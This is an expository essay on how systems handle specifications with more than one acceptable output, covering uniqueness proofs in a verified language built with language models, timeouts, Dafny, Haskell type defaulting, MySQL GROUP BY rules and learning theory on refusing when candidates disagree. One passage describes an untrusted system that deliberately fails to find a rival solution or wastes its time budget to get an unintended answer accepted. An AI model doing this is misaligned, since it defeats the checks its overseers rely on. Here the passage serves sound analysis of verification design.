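If M stops, the machine can find the rival solution by running M long enough. If M never stops, the machine needs a proof of that fact, and whatever sound system of axioms it uses, some programs that never stop have no such proof. Otherwise it could run M while searching for a proof, and one of the two would always succeed, which would solve the halting problem. So some specifications have a unique solution that the machine can never prove unique.

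In pure first-order logic, by contrast, the difficulty is detecting that uniqueness fails. The symbols have no fixed meaning, so uniqueness has to hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms. A systematic search through all proofs eventually confirms uniqueness if it holds, but may never end if it doesn't.

### When the test runs out of time

Any practical test needs a time limit, so it has three possible outcomes: a proof of uniqueness, two different solutions, or no result in the time allowed. A proof checker can verify the proof. For a specification like the one about M, the two solutions can be verified by evaluating the specification on both outputs, so nobody has to trust the program that found them. A timeout provides no such evidence and, as in Djinnlang, doesn't show what caused it.

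If the machine treats a timeout as ambiguity, it will refuse some clear tasks. If it assumes instead that the task is clear, it will answer some ambiguous ones, and their authors won't learn that other solutions exist.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 tasks are clear and 100 are ambiguous, and the test times out on 60 clear tasks and 5 ambiguous ones but classifies the rest correctly. If the machine refuses whenever the test times out, it refuses 160 tasks, 60 of them needlessly, and answers only clear ones. If it answers after a timeout, it refuses only 95 tasks, but 5 of its 905 answers involve an undisclosed choice among several solutions. With these invented numbers, answering after a timeout is worthwhile only if one such choice does less harm, on average, than 12 needless refusals.

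Existing tools handle timeouts according to the consequences of a mistake. Soos and Meel describe an earlier tool that also looks for a small set of variables that determines the rest. If its solver finds a rival pair or runs out of time, the tool keeps the variable in the set. The final set may then be larger than necessary, but it still determines everything else, and the search is faster. Treating a timeout as ambiguity does little harm there, but the same rule can make a refusing machine reject a task that has only one solution. Djinnlang's design accepts that risk, since it requires a proof of uniqueness for every function.

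The case for treating timeouts as ambiguity is much stronger when the system that runs the test is not trusted. Such a system could deliberately fail to find a second solution, or waste the time allowed. If timeouts counted as clarity, it could then choose among the solutions and get an unintended one accepted. When timeouts count as ambiguity, they lead only to refusals, although the system could still use them to refuse clear tasks.

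The usefulness lost to this policy depends on the prover. With a weak one, most long specifications would time out, and the refusal rate would reflect the prover's limits more than the tasks' ambiguity. A better prover would clear many of these tasks without letting through additional ambiguous ones. Comparing several sampled programs can't replace the prover. Although it may find two programs that meet the specification but behave differently, it can't show that no such pair exists.

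### What the test needs to know

The test needs a standard for when two outputs count as equivalent, and the designer sets it in the x ≠ y part of the formula. If the output is a list of common elements in any order, the designer can replace x ≠ y with "x and y do not contain the same elements". If the output is a binary number that may have extra zeros, the replacement is "x and y do not have the same value". To make running time count as a difference, the designer would have to include it in the output.

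The choice of standard also affects whether the test can finish. When the requested output is a program, two outputs are easy to compare as text, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether they behave alike. A standard based on behavior can therefore cause timeouts even when the rest of the specification is simple.

The test needs no information about who wrote the specification. The formula contains the specification, a copy of it and the equivalence standard, and a designer can set the standard and the time limit in advance for everyone. For the set-splitting constraints, the solver will therefore return a pair of rival splits to both the teacher and the doctor.

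## What happens when a language rejects every ambiguous specification?

Djinnlang produces no program until a language model has proved that any two acceptable outputs are equal. Its designers compiled four programs under this rule, one of them from a specification of more than 4,000 lines, so the rule doesn't make useful software impossible. But they prepared the specifications to satisfy it, and nobody has measured how many ordinary specifications it would reject. Some older languages have narrower rules of the same kind, and their users' complaints give a better idea of how such rules make a language less useful.

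### The obligations for one function

Djinnlang's translator, a conventional program with no AI in it, turns each function into a list of obligations, which are things to prove or to write. Henniger and colleagues print the list for the earlier example of finding the largest number in a list. The language model has to supply four things:

1. A proof of uniqueness. Suppose o₁ and o₂ are both acceptable outputs for the same list. Both are in the list, and every element is at most o₁, so o₂ ≤ o₁. Swapping the two gives o₁ ≤ o₂, so they are equal.
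2. A proof of existence. In a list with one element, that element is acceptable. In a longer list, the larger of the first element and the largest of the rest is acceptable.
3. An implementation, which has to finish on every permitted input.
4. A proof of correctness, which shows that the implementation's output meets the constraints for every non-empty list.

Uniqueness can't be proved if the specification omits the requirement that the result be in the list, and existence can't be proved if it omits the precondition. A correct implementation already shows that an acceptable output exists, but asking for a separate existence proof helps distinguish a contradictory specification from a bad program.

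If a function's author promises callers that the output has some property, the model must also derive that property from the constraints. If the specification uses another function, the model must prove that the call meets that function's precondition.

Dafny checks all of this, with a limit of 120 seconds for each obligation. The model can fill in only the blanks. If it rewords an obligation or uses an "assume" statement to skip a proof step, the toolchain rejects the solution.

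The uniqueness proof can expose mistakes that are easy to overlook. One specification describes how to write a number as text. It counts digits from the right, starting with k = 0, and puts digit k at position |s| − 1 − k of the text s, where |s| is the length and the first character is at position 0. An author who writes |s| − k instead shifts every digit one place to the right. Dafny would catch both of the resulting faults. The last digit falls outside the text, and the first character could be anything because no constraint applies to it.

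### Four programs

Henniger and colleagues gave three specifications to two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra. The specifications describe a Sudoku solver, an LZ77 compressor, and a virtual machine that runs programs written in a small language. Both models met all 256 obligations in a single run for each program, although they could correct their work within a run whenever Dafny reported an error. The table gives the cost and time to a first verified version.

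| Program | Lines of specification | Obligations | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT 6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 61 | $51, 1.8 hours | $4.31, 13 minutes |
| LZ77 compressor | 81 | 63 | $236, 6.3 hours | $8.87, 23 minutes |
| Virtual machine | 166 | 132 | $73, 1.3 hours | $3.02, 13 minutes |

The researchers estimated the costs from list prices because they used flat-rate subscriptions. They warn that the two columns aren't directly comparable, because Claude's figures include a charge for stored context that the logs for Astra don't record. The difference is still large, and much of it comes from how much each model wrote. For the compressor, Claude wrote 2,339 lines of proof and Astra wrote 206.

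Astra's cheaper programs were much slower than Claude's. After each model had one round of optimization, Claude's Sudoku solver was about 370 times as fast as Astra's on the hard puzzles. Its compressor was about 40 times as fast on 4 MB of text, and its virtual machine was about 10 times as fast over a billion steps. Before that round, Astra's Sudoku solver had failed to finish the hard puzzles in 15 minutes, and its compressor had run out of stack memory and crashed on all three test files. Both programs had passed verification. Dafny's proof covers which output a function returns, but it doesn't guarantee that a real computer has enough time or memory to return it.

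The fourth program is Djinnlang's own translator, which its designers specified in Djinnlang. The specification has 4,088 lines and produces 2,106 obligations. To satisfy them, Astra wrote 4,715 lines of program and 31,823 lines of proof, nearly eight lines of proof for every line of specification. This took several days and would have cost about $1,950 at list prices.

Henniger and colleagues concede that no conventional compiler needs hours to translate 81 lines. They recommend Djinnlang for programs that people write once and depend on for a long time. The prices will probably fall, so cost seems a weaker objection to the rule than the effort it requires from authors.

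### Specifications written for the rule

This shows that current models can do the proofs when a specification is unambiguous, but not how often specifications would be unambiguous. The researchers favored programs they could specify fairly elegantly. Language models drafted the three benchmark specifications, and the researchers checked them. An ambiguous draft would have needed another revision before the experiment began.

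The only recorded refusals come from the translator. The toolchain exposed four bugs in the translator's draft specification, each through an obligation that the model could not meet because the draft was wrong. This is good evidence that the rule catches mistakes. But Henniger and colleagues don't say how many of the four bugs were ambiguities and how many were contradictions, or how many drafts failed the uniqueness proof even though their author found them acceptable.

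The benchmark specifications show what authors have to add to make a task unambiguous. A published Sudoku puzzle has one solution, but a user can enter a grid that has many. An empty grid has about 6.7 × 10²¹. The specification therefore requires the completion that gives the smallest number when its 81 cells are read as one number. It does this by requiring that, for each cell the puzzle left empty, no other completion has the same digits in all earlier cells and a smaller digit in that cell.

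Few users would care about that choice, but it restricts the implementation. A fast solver usually first fills the cell with the fewest remaining options. On a puzzle with several solutions, the first completion it finds may not be the smallest, so the solver has to keep searching.

The compressor shows a larger cost. An ordinary specification would require only that decompression recover the original text, leaving the program free to trade size against speed. Djinnlang would reject that specification because many different compressed files would satisfy it. Henniger and colleagues used a specification that requires the fewest possible tokens (the units of the compressed file). Claude's compressor cost $236, most of it spent on proving that no shorter encoding exists. Part of that money therefore went toward a level of compression that an author might have been willing to leave unspecified.

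### Where Djinnlang permits ambiguity

Djinnlang's rule against ambiguity exempts relations, which are named sets of constraints that produce no program of their own. Without this exemption, the rule would be much harder to work with. One relation accepts every rearrangement of a list, so a list of ten different numbers has 3,628,800 acceptable outputs. A sorting function can use this relation and also require ascending order, which leaves only one acceptable output, so the function passes.

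A function that sorts whole numbers would pass the uniqueness proof, because swapping two equal numbers leaves the list unchanged. A function that sorts people by age would fail, because two people of the same age could appear in either order. The author would have to add a second criterion, such as keeping people of the same age in their original order.

A relation can also be ambiguous in only one direction. Henniger and colleagues define one between numbers and their written forms, which can start with any amount of white space. The number 12 therefore has unlimited written forms, but each form stands for only one number. A function that reads numbers can use the relation as it is, but one that writes them needs an added constraint, such as requiring the first character to be a digit.

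This exemption only postpones the choice. The teacher who wants any two equal teams can state the constraints as a relation, but to get a program, they have to put the constraints in a function and specify which split it should return. Djinnlang currently has no way to declare that any acceptable output will do.

The uniqueness proof compares only outputs, so programs that satisfy the same specification can still differ in running time and memory use. Henniger and colleagues plan to let specification writers limit running time, because attackers could overload a correct program with inputs that make it run very slowly.

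They also propose relaxing the rule for outputs whose details rarely matter, such as the exact wording of an error message or the choice between equivalent library calls. In their own translator, error messages make up a fair amount of the specification because the rule requires the author to specify every word. As a first step, they suggest letting a specification call a function that the language model has written freely. The author would then decide in advance which parts of the output to leave open.

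### What the rule leaves out

Djinnlang has procedures for actions whose order matters, such as printing and reading files, and its rule against ambiguity covers that order too. An author can't tell a procedure to act on each element of a set in turn if the set has no natural order, because the specification wouldn't determine which action comes first.

The gap is more serious for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once and share data. If two processes each add a line to a log, either line may come first, and a programmer usually accepts both results. Fixing the order would remove the ambiguity but also much of the benefit of running the processes at once. Djinnlang doesn't support shared data or interleaved steps. Henniger and colleagues say that reconciling the rule with specification languages for such systems is an open problem.

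A timeout doesn't show what caused it, so the designers suggest a tool that would look for small counterexamples while the author types. In some cases, the author would then see a concrete example of what is wrong instead of a timeout.

### Choosing an element in Dafny

Dafny itself had a narrower rule of this kind years before Djinnlang. A Dafny programmer can ask for any value that meets a condition. For example, a sorting algorithm can compare elements with any "pivot", because the sorted list is the same whichever one it chooses. Leino (2015) explains in *Compiling Hilbert's ε operator* that Dafny lets a statement choose any such value, but requires a choice inside a compiled function to have only one possible value.

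Dafny's reason is consistency, not the author's intent. Its proofs rely on a function always returning the same output for the same input. Suppose the function Pick returns some element of a set. The union of A and B is the same set as the union of B and A, so Pick must return the same element for both, even if the computer stores the elements in a different order. Leino considers always returning the smallest element, but some kinds of data have no obvious order. The program could also store all its earlier choices, but would become slower and slower. Leino concludes that it is easier to restrict the language.

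Programmers discuss this restriction in the GitHub thread *The value of a let-such-that expression must be uniquely determined*. A function that took an arbitrary element from a set did not compile, although the same code compiled as a method, whose result need not be uniquely determined. One programmer got the function to compile by specifying the smallest element, which took more than twenty lines of proof that every non-empty finite set of whole numbers has one. The code seems to have been for adding up a set, where the order of the elements doesn't affect the total.

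Dafny checks each choice, so it can reject a program even when its final output is unique. Djinnlang avoids this problem by testing only the function's final output.

### Missing types in Haskell

The programming language Haskell rejects an expression when the types in it are ambiguous. The function read turns text into a value, and show turns a value back into text. In the expression show (read s), nothing determines the type of the value in between. If s is "7", the result would be "7" for a whole number but "7.0" for a floating-point number. The compiler reports an error, which the programmer can fix by naming the type.

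On its own, this rule would reject very simple arithmetic. The numeral 4 can have any numeric type in Haskell, so an instruction to print the negative of 4 is ambiguous. Haskell's designers thought demanding a type there was pedantic and, after much debate, added a defaulting rule. *Type variable defaulting*, in the guide to the main Haskell compiler, GHC, lists the conditions. At least one of the operations applied to the unknown type must be numeric, and all of them must come from the standard libraries. If both conditions hold, the compiler tries Integer, which holds whole numbers of any size, then Double, which holds floating-point numbers.

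This default is a convention, and it can change the result. Printing 2⁶⁴ normally gives 18446744073709551616. But a programmer can replace a file's list of default types. If the new list begins with Int, which has 64 bits on most current machines, the same expression prints 0.

Simon Peyton Jones, one of Haskell's designers, defended the narrow conditions on a mailing list (Peyton-Jones, 2000, *Num class*). He explained that the compiler applies defaults silently and that they affect what a program means, so the committee deliberately made them rare. He conceded that a more liberal rule would almost certainly be more convenient for some programs.

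Users mostly lost convenience. *Gentle Introduction to Haskell 98, Online Supplement Part 20* notes that adding types by hand "gets tedious fast". In *context rules for "default"*, the computer scientist Doug McIlroy (2006) asked for the reason behind the condition about standard libraries, which he said makes it hard to introduce new general functions that accept integers. For example, if a programmer defines a class of printable types with its own function, `view`, that does the same as `show`, then `show 2` compiles but `view 2` does not.

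GHC has since loosened the rule in several ways. Its interactive mode, where people try out short expressions, accepts many more of them. For instance, it prints an empty list as [] by assuming a placeholder type for the elements. The choice of type can still affect the output, since an empty list of characters would print as a pair of quotation marks. GHC's *Named default declarations* describes an optional extension, available from version 9.12.1, that lets programmers set defaults for any class and share them between files. The programmer who wrote view can now make view 2 compile, and everyone who imports that default gets the same choice.

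### Arbitrary values in MySQL

MySQL's case is different because the database system accepted ambiguous queries at first and rejected them only after people had written a great deal of software. These queries use GROUP BY, which gathers the rows of a table into groups and returns one row for each group. MySQL's developers give the example of a table of the languages spoken in each country. If a query groups the rows by language and asks for the language and the country code, the group for French contains Belgium, France and others, but its row in the result can hold only one code.

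In MySQL 5.6, the server was "free to choose any value from each group". The same query might return Belgium one day and France after an upgrade. The user may well have meant to count the countries and forgotten to write COUNT, but MySQL returned a plausible table without a warning.

A stricter mode had existed for years, but the developers could not make it the default because it rejected too many queries. It followed a 1992 standard under which a query may select a column only if the query groups by that column or summarizes it, for example with a count or a maximum. The mode therefore rejected a query that grouped by country code and selected each country's code, name and number of languages, even though each code belongs to one country, so there is only one possible name.

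Version 5.7.5 replaced this with a better test and switched it on by default. The new test accepts a column if the GROUP BY columns determine its value, which database researchers call functional dependence. MySQL's *Better ONLY_FULL_GROUP_BY mode* describes the procedure, which starts with the GROUP BY columns and keeps adding columns that they determine.

A shop stores customer details in two tables, customer1 and customer2. A query joins them on customer1.id = customer2.id, groups the rows by customer1.id, and selects each customer's address and total payments. Because the two ids are equal, MySQL adds customer2.id to the set of columns known to have a single value in each group. That column is a primary key, so no two rows of customer2 share a value in it. MySQL therefore adds every other column of that table, including the address, and accepts the query. If it had been unable to add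 the address, it would have returned an error.

This test takes much less computation than a proof by a language model. The design target was a slowdown of less than 2% on the affected queries. But the test also rejects some queries that have only one possible result. For example, MySQL 9.7 still rejects a query that groups by two expressions and selects their sum, even though the two values determine the sum. The query's author can avoid this by computing the groups in an inner query first.

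In MySQL, an author can also write ANY_VALUE(address) to accept whichever address the server picks, or turn off the test. The manual recommends ANY_VALUE both to authors who don't care which value they get and to those who know that the data contain only one. The query looks the same in both cases. If an author is wrong about there being only one value, or the data change later, MySQL will return an arbitrary address without raising an error.

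### What the change did to existing software

WordPress, a widely used system for running websites, never adopted the stricter rule. In *Changeset 27072*, the developer nacin (2014) made it switch off several strict settings, including this one, whenever it connects to a database. WordPress' bug report *sql_mode ANSI is incompatible with WP in MySQL 5.7.5+* describes how the page that lists a site's images and other media fails to load when the setting stays on by accident.

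The query behind that failure counts posts by year and month and sorts the results by post date. Each month can contain many dates, and the query doesn't specify which one to sort by, so MySQL rejected it and the page broke. But any date in March comes before any date in April of the same year, so the months would have appeared in the same order whichever dates MySQL picked.

Years later, the contributor malthert asked WordPress to stop disabling the rule, arguing in *Remove ONLY_FULL_GROUP_BY from incompatible wpdb modes* that the project was creating future problems for itself. In December 2024, OllieJones investigated and replied that the change would cause errors in various plugins, including the online-shop plugin WooCommerce. desrosj marked the request "wontfix" in January 2025. Plugin authors can still test their own code under the rule, but OllieJones advised them not to leave it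 on in released versions, where it could break other people's plugins.

A survey of Java software found almost no queries that select a column without grouping by it or summarizing it. *On the Prevalence, Impact, and Evolution of SQL Code Smells* (Muse, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) examined 150 open-source projects with an average of 121 database queries each, or about 18,000 in total. The tool used in the study found no queries of this kind in the latest versions of the projects and a few in older ones.

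That is the closest available figure to a rejection rate for ordinary code, but it probably understates the problem. Only about half of the queries retrieve data, and most of those probably don't use GROUP BY. The tool can miss more than a quarter of the queries in a program, and its definition doesn't cover sorting, so it would have missed the WordPress query. Some of the projects may also have used databases that already rejected these queries, in which case their developers would have had to fix them before publishing.

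If so, the survey and the WordPress case are compatible. People who write under such a rule from the beginning adapt to it, often easily, but software written without it may depend on ambiguous queries in so many places that nobody wants to fix them. Djinnlang has no old software to break, so its strict rule is easier to introduce. A machine that had to accept specifications people have already written would face a problem more like MySQL's.

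## How often can a system answer if it refuses on any disagreement?

Djinnlang rejects a whole function if even one input has two acceptable outputs. A milder policy, the unanimity rule, decides input by input. The system answers when every candidate program that fits the task gives the same output, and refuses otherwise. If the intended program is one of the candidates, the system never gives a wrong answer.

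How often the system answers depends mainly on how many candidates it has to consider. With a few simple candidates, two examples can settle the answer for most inputs. If every possible program is a candidate, a system that learns from examples can only repeat the examples it has seen.

### Always right or "I don't know"

Computer scientists have studied this rule since at least the 1980s as a way to learn from examples. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learning procedure reliable if the program it produces is correct whenever it answers "yes" or "no" and returns "I don't know" on every other input.

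A procedure can be perfectly reliable without looking at any examples if the program it produces always returns "I don't know". Rivest and Sloan therefore also require the program to be useful. The user picks two small numbers, ε and δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the program must return "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

Their method is to keep a list of all the formulas that fit the examples and to answer only where the whole list agrees. Learning theorists call this list the version space. Suppose an input consists of four yes-or-no values, a, b, c and d, and the candidates are the 16 rules that return yes when every value in some chosen set is yes. (One of them has an empty set and always returns yes.) Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the system sees two examples:

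1110 → yes
0111 → no

The example 1110 eliminates every rule that requires d. In 0111, b and c are yes, so a rule that doesn't require d can return no only if it requires a. Four rules remain: "a", "a and b", "a and c", and "a, b and c". All four return no on the eight inputs where a is no, and yes on the two inputs where a, b and c are all yes. They disagree on the other six, so coverage after two examples is 10 of the 16 inputs.

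If the candidates are instead all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no values, the system can answer only the two inputs it has already seen.

Rivest and Sloan wanted a program to learn complicated concepts, such as who counts as a dependent for US income tax. They kept the list of candidates short by having a teacher split the concept into small steps, each of which joins two items with "and" or "or". The finished program could classify nearly everyone but return "I don't know" for a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. If a standard assumption of cryptography is true, no efficient procedure can learn every formula of moderate size without such steps, even approximately. Their method's coverage therefore depends on a teacher who already knows how to divide the concept into steps.

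### From examples to specifications

The unanimity rule can also be applied to formal tasks. The candidates are the programs the system could write, and the specification, rather than a set of examples, rules some of them out. The programs that remain are the solutions. If the system can write any computable program, the solutions agree on an input exactly when the specification allows only one output for it. For the original hours-minutes-seconds specification, a system following the unanimity rule would answer 3,481 of any 3,600 consecutive inputs, or 96.7%, instead of refusing the whole task.

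The analogy fails when the task's author has no particular solution in mind. Learning theory assumes that exactly one candidate is right, so an answer on a disputed input always risks an error. But the teacher who wants two equal teams would accept any equal split. A system following the rule would answer that task only for the empty set, and all its refusals would be needless.

Learners can also wait for more examples to rule out candidates. But a specification is all the information its author has supplied, so any disagreement between its solutions remains until somebody asks the author.

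The theorems about coverage assume that the examples and the later inputs come from the same random source. But an author who writes three examples chooses them by hand, perhaps to show typical cases, and may later run the program on unusual ones. The unanimity rule still makes no errors on those inputs, but it may refuse far more of them than the theorems predict.

### What it costs to make no errors

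In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener worked out how much coverage the rule can guarantee. Their system is given m random examples of the true function and a set F of candidates that includes it.

No rule that is certain to make no errors can answer more inputs than the unanimity rule. If two candidates fit the examples but disagree on a new input, either could be the true function. Any answer would be wrong in at least one of those cases, so a rule that must never err has to refuse.

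For a finite set F, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

1 − O(|F| + ln(1/δ)) / m

where |F| is the number of candidates and O hides a constant factor. This holds for every distribution of inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also construct a case in which no error-free rule does better, apart from the constant.

The number of candidates makes this guarantee expensive. A system that always answers, using any candidate that fits the examples, has a much better one. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

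(ln |F| + ln(2/δ)) / m

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this system gives wrong answers on at most 0.18% of inputs. The coverage guarantee for the unanimity rule gives no useful bound until the number of examples is also around a million, depending on the hidden constant. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates, which adds only 0.69 to ln |F| but doubles the number of examples the unanimity rule needs.

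Ordinary programming languages allow far too many programs for this guarantee to be useful. There are about 10³⁰ strings of just 100 bits, the length of 12 or 13 characters of code. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and a system can do much better on a particular task, especially if a limit on complexity reduces the number of candidates.

With infinitely many candidates, coverage can be zero however many examples the system sees. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for linear classifiers, which in two dimensions are straight lines with a "yes" side and a "no" side. Suppose all inputs lie on a circle and the true line misses the circle, so the right answer is always no. For any new point on the circle, some line cuts off a small arc that contains the new point and none of the examples. That line fits all the examples but returns yes for the new point, while the true line returns no. The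 unanimity rule therefore refuses every new input, though a system that picked any line that fits the examples would soon be right almost every time.

Guaranteed coverage can be much higher for other distributions. If the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell-shaped clouds of points), a small subset of the examples usually determines which lines are still possible, so the guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as the examples accumulate. The bound on the size of that subset grows like (ln m)ᵈ, where m is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. For a million examples, and ignoring constants, this is about 190 in two dimensions. In ten dimensions it is about 250 billion, far more than the number of examples, so the bound guarantees no coverage.

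For linear classifiers, the system can apply the rule without listing any candidates. It adds the new input to the examples, with "yes" as its answer, and searches for a line that fits them all. It then repeats the search with "no" as the answer, and refuses if both searches succeed. Like the test that copies a specification, this method looks for two conflicting answers to the same input.

### Trading mistakes for refusals

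Requiring the system never to make a mistake causes much of this loss of usefulness. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum study a system that receives inputs one at a time and learns the right answer after each, even if it refused, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. An adversary chooses the inputs and the function that determines the right answers.

Their simplest example works like a lock with a single code of n bits. For each string, the system must say whether it is the code. If no mistakes are allowed, the system has to refuse every new string until it has seen the code or ruled out all the other strings, which can take 2ⁿ − 1 refusals, or 1,048,575 for a 20-bit code. If one mistake is allowed, the system never has to refuse. It can answer no until the code arrives, make its one mistake there, and answer correctly from then on.

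The same trade-off applies to any finite set H of candidates. To avoid all mistakes, the system refuses whenever the remaining candidates disagree. After each refusal, learning the right answer eliminates at least one candidate, so there are at most |H| − 1 refusals.

With one mistake allowed, the system counts how many candidates give each answer. If fewer than √|H| are in the minority, it gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it refuses, and learning the right answer then eliminates at least √|H| candidates, so it refuses this way at most √|H| times. If the majority is ever wrong, fewer than √|H| candidates survive. The system then goes back to refusing on any disagreement, which adds at most √|H| refusals. The total is at most 2√|H|. Sayedi and colleagues reduce it to about √(2|H|) by adjusting the cutoff as candidates are eliminated.

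They compare the system's permitted mistake to a second egg in a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, you have to try every floor from the bottom up. With two, you can skip floors until one breaks, and about 14 drops are enough for 100 floors.

For k permitted mistakes, the bound on refusals is (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1)). With a million candidates, it falls quickly:

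| Mistakes allowed | Most refusals needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The last row uses a simple majority vote, in which each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates.

This method tracks every candidate, so it is too slow for large sets. Sayedi and colleagues give faster methods for some sets with a simple structure. One such set contains every rule of the form "b or d or g", which returns yes if at least one of the named values is yes. With 100 values, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules. The fast method makes at most 50 mistakes, and at most 100 mistakes and refusals combined.

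Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which inputs the system gets wrong. The bounds limit how many mistakes it makes, but not when it makes them or how much harm they do. In the lock example, the system's only mistake is on the one string that opens the lock. Similarly, if exactly one of a million commands would delete a company's records, a system that called every command safe would be wrong only about that one.

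The bounds also require someone to report the right answer every time. A refusal prompts the person who wrote the task to respond. But if the system returns the wrong program, that person may not notice, and the system then cannot detect that it has used up its permitted mistake.

### A test on questions about geography

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) tests the unanimity rule on GeoQuery, a collection of 880 English questions about US geography. Each question comes with a logical form, a formal query that a computer can run on a database. The system was trained on 600 of the questions and tested on translating the other 280 into logical forms.

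The system treats a question as a collection of words and assumes that each word always contributes the same pieces, called predicates, to the logical form. It can therefore interpret a new phrase by adding and subtracting examples. Suppose it has seen "cities in Ohio", "area of Iowa" and "cities in Iowa". Adding the words of the first two phrases and subtracting those of the third leaves "area of Ohio". The same addition and subtraction on the logical forms gives the predicates for that phrase. Every word-to-predicate mapping that fits the examples gives this result, even if the mappings differ on which word contributes which predicate.

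Infinitely many mappings can fit the examples, but the system only has to compare two. Khani and colleagues prove that if two of these mappings, chosen in a suitably random way, give the same output for an input, then with probability 1 all of them do.

Every answer the system gave on the test questions was right (100% precision). It found the right predicates for 70% of the questions. For 84% of those, only one arrangement of the predicates matched a pattern from the training data, so the system produced a full logical form for 59% of all the questions, or about 165.

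The best earlier system had a precision and recall of 91.1%, or about 255 right answers and 25 wrong ones if it answered every question. By this rough comparison, the unanimity rule lost about 90 right answers and prevented 25 wrong ones. Khani and colleagues caution that the figures aren't quite comparable, partly because the other systems had more hand-designed features.

The guarantee of 100% precision holds only if the true mapping is among the candidates. GeoQuery breaks that assumption. For example, "largest" means longest for a river but biggest for a city. Khani and colleagues handled such cases by using pairs of neighboring words instead of single words, but acknowledge that their assumptions are still incorrect for real data. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the perfect score they observed. No errors in 165 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about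 1.8%.

In the earlier example with four yes-or-no values, suppose the author means "a is yes and d is no". This rule fits both examples (1110 → yes and 0111 → no), but it isn't one of the 16 candidates. On the input 1111, the four remaining rules all return yes, but the right answer is no, and the system can't detect the error from the examples.

Including more candidates makes this mistake less likely, but it can only increase disagreement. A system whose candidates are all 65,536 functions can't make the mistake, but it also can't answer for inputs outside its examples. A logical specification has a big advantage over examples because it can constrain every input. The system can then consider every possible program and still find only one acceptable output. The intended program is among the candidates unless the specification wrongly excludes it.

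### Comparing programs written by language models

Nobody can list all the programs that a language model might write for a task, so several research groups use a sample. They have a model write multiple programs for the same task and compare how the programs behave. The system refuses if the behavior differs too much. The tasks in these studies are in English, and hidden tests or a reference program determine whether an answer is right.

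Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, report how coverage changes as the refusal rule gets stricter. They collected 100 programs per task, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku, and ran them on inputs that GPT-4o generated. They then grouped programs with identical outputs. The system returned a program from the largest group if that group was big enough, and otherwise refused.

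On 212 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, the system answered 36.8% with an error rate of 2%. With a stricter threshold, which required about 57 of the 100 programs to agree, it answered 15.6% and made no errors. It would have answered even fewer if all 100 had to agree. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the thresholds using the same tasks. The system also gave only 33 answers at the stricter threshold, so its true error rate there could plausibly be as high as about 9%.

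Coverage should increase as models improve. In the same study, GPT-4.1 wrote correct programs for about 66% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 37% for GPT-4o. Ravuri and Amarasinghe set each model's threshold so that the share of tasks it answered correctly matched that model's figure. The error rates they give imply that GPT-4.1 answered 76% of the tasks and was wrong in about 13% of its answers, while GPT-4o answered 41% and was wrong in about 10%. Both models are now far behind the best, so a current model would probably have much higher coverage.

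Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, compared only five programs per task, all from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They used symbolic execution, which represents inputs as variables and so can compare programs on many inputs at once. They treated two programs as equivalent if the tool found no difference within ten seconds, even if it timed out.

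They report how often the rule was right to accept or refuse, rather than its coverage. One version was right in 81.2% of cases and another in 77.8%, compared with 36.5% for a rule based on the model's probabilities for its own programs. Most of the wrong decisions were refusals of correct programs. The paper gives the share of wrongly accepted programs as 0.01%, but LiveCodeBench had only 831 problems at the time, so a single error would be 0.12%. The intended figure is probably 1%, which would also make the shares add up to nearly 100%. They had removed some of the incorrect programs to balance the data, so none of these shares would apply directly to ordinary use.

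*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) tested the strict version of the rule, which treats any observed disagreement as a warning. Sixteen models wrote ten programs for each task in MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems. The study then compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs per task.

Their main theorem relates disagreement to error. Suppose each input has only one right output. If two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that two random programs disagree is therefore at most the probability that one is wrong plus the probability that the other is wrong:

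disagreement ≤ 2 × error

Any disagreement proves that the model sometimes makes errors on the task. But the theorem doesn't limit the error when the programs agree, because they can all be wrong in the same way.

In the experiment, the ten programs disagreed on about two-thirds of the tasks where a model made errors (69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval). When the programs agreed, they still returned the wrong output 19% of the time on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Refusing on any disagreement therefore cut the error rate on MBPP by less than half. Using 50 programs from GPT-4o instead of ten increased the share of MBPP tasks with errors that disagreement exposed from 72% to 81%, but raised the cost from $9 to $44.

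A system can also miss differences between the programs it has collected when it compares them. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) describes ProbeGen, a tool that uses a language model to search for such differences, but it can still miss some.

### Why sampled programs disagree

When sampled programs disagree, the task may be ambiguous or the model may have made a mistake in some of them, and the samples look the same in both cases. A clear task such as finding the largest number in a list will produce disagreement if some of the programs fail on lists of negative numbers. An ambiguous request to remove duplicates may produce no disagreement, because models typically interpret it the same way.

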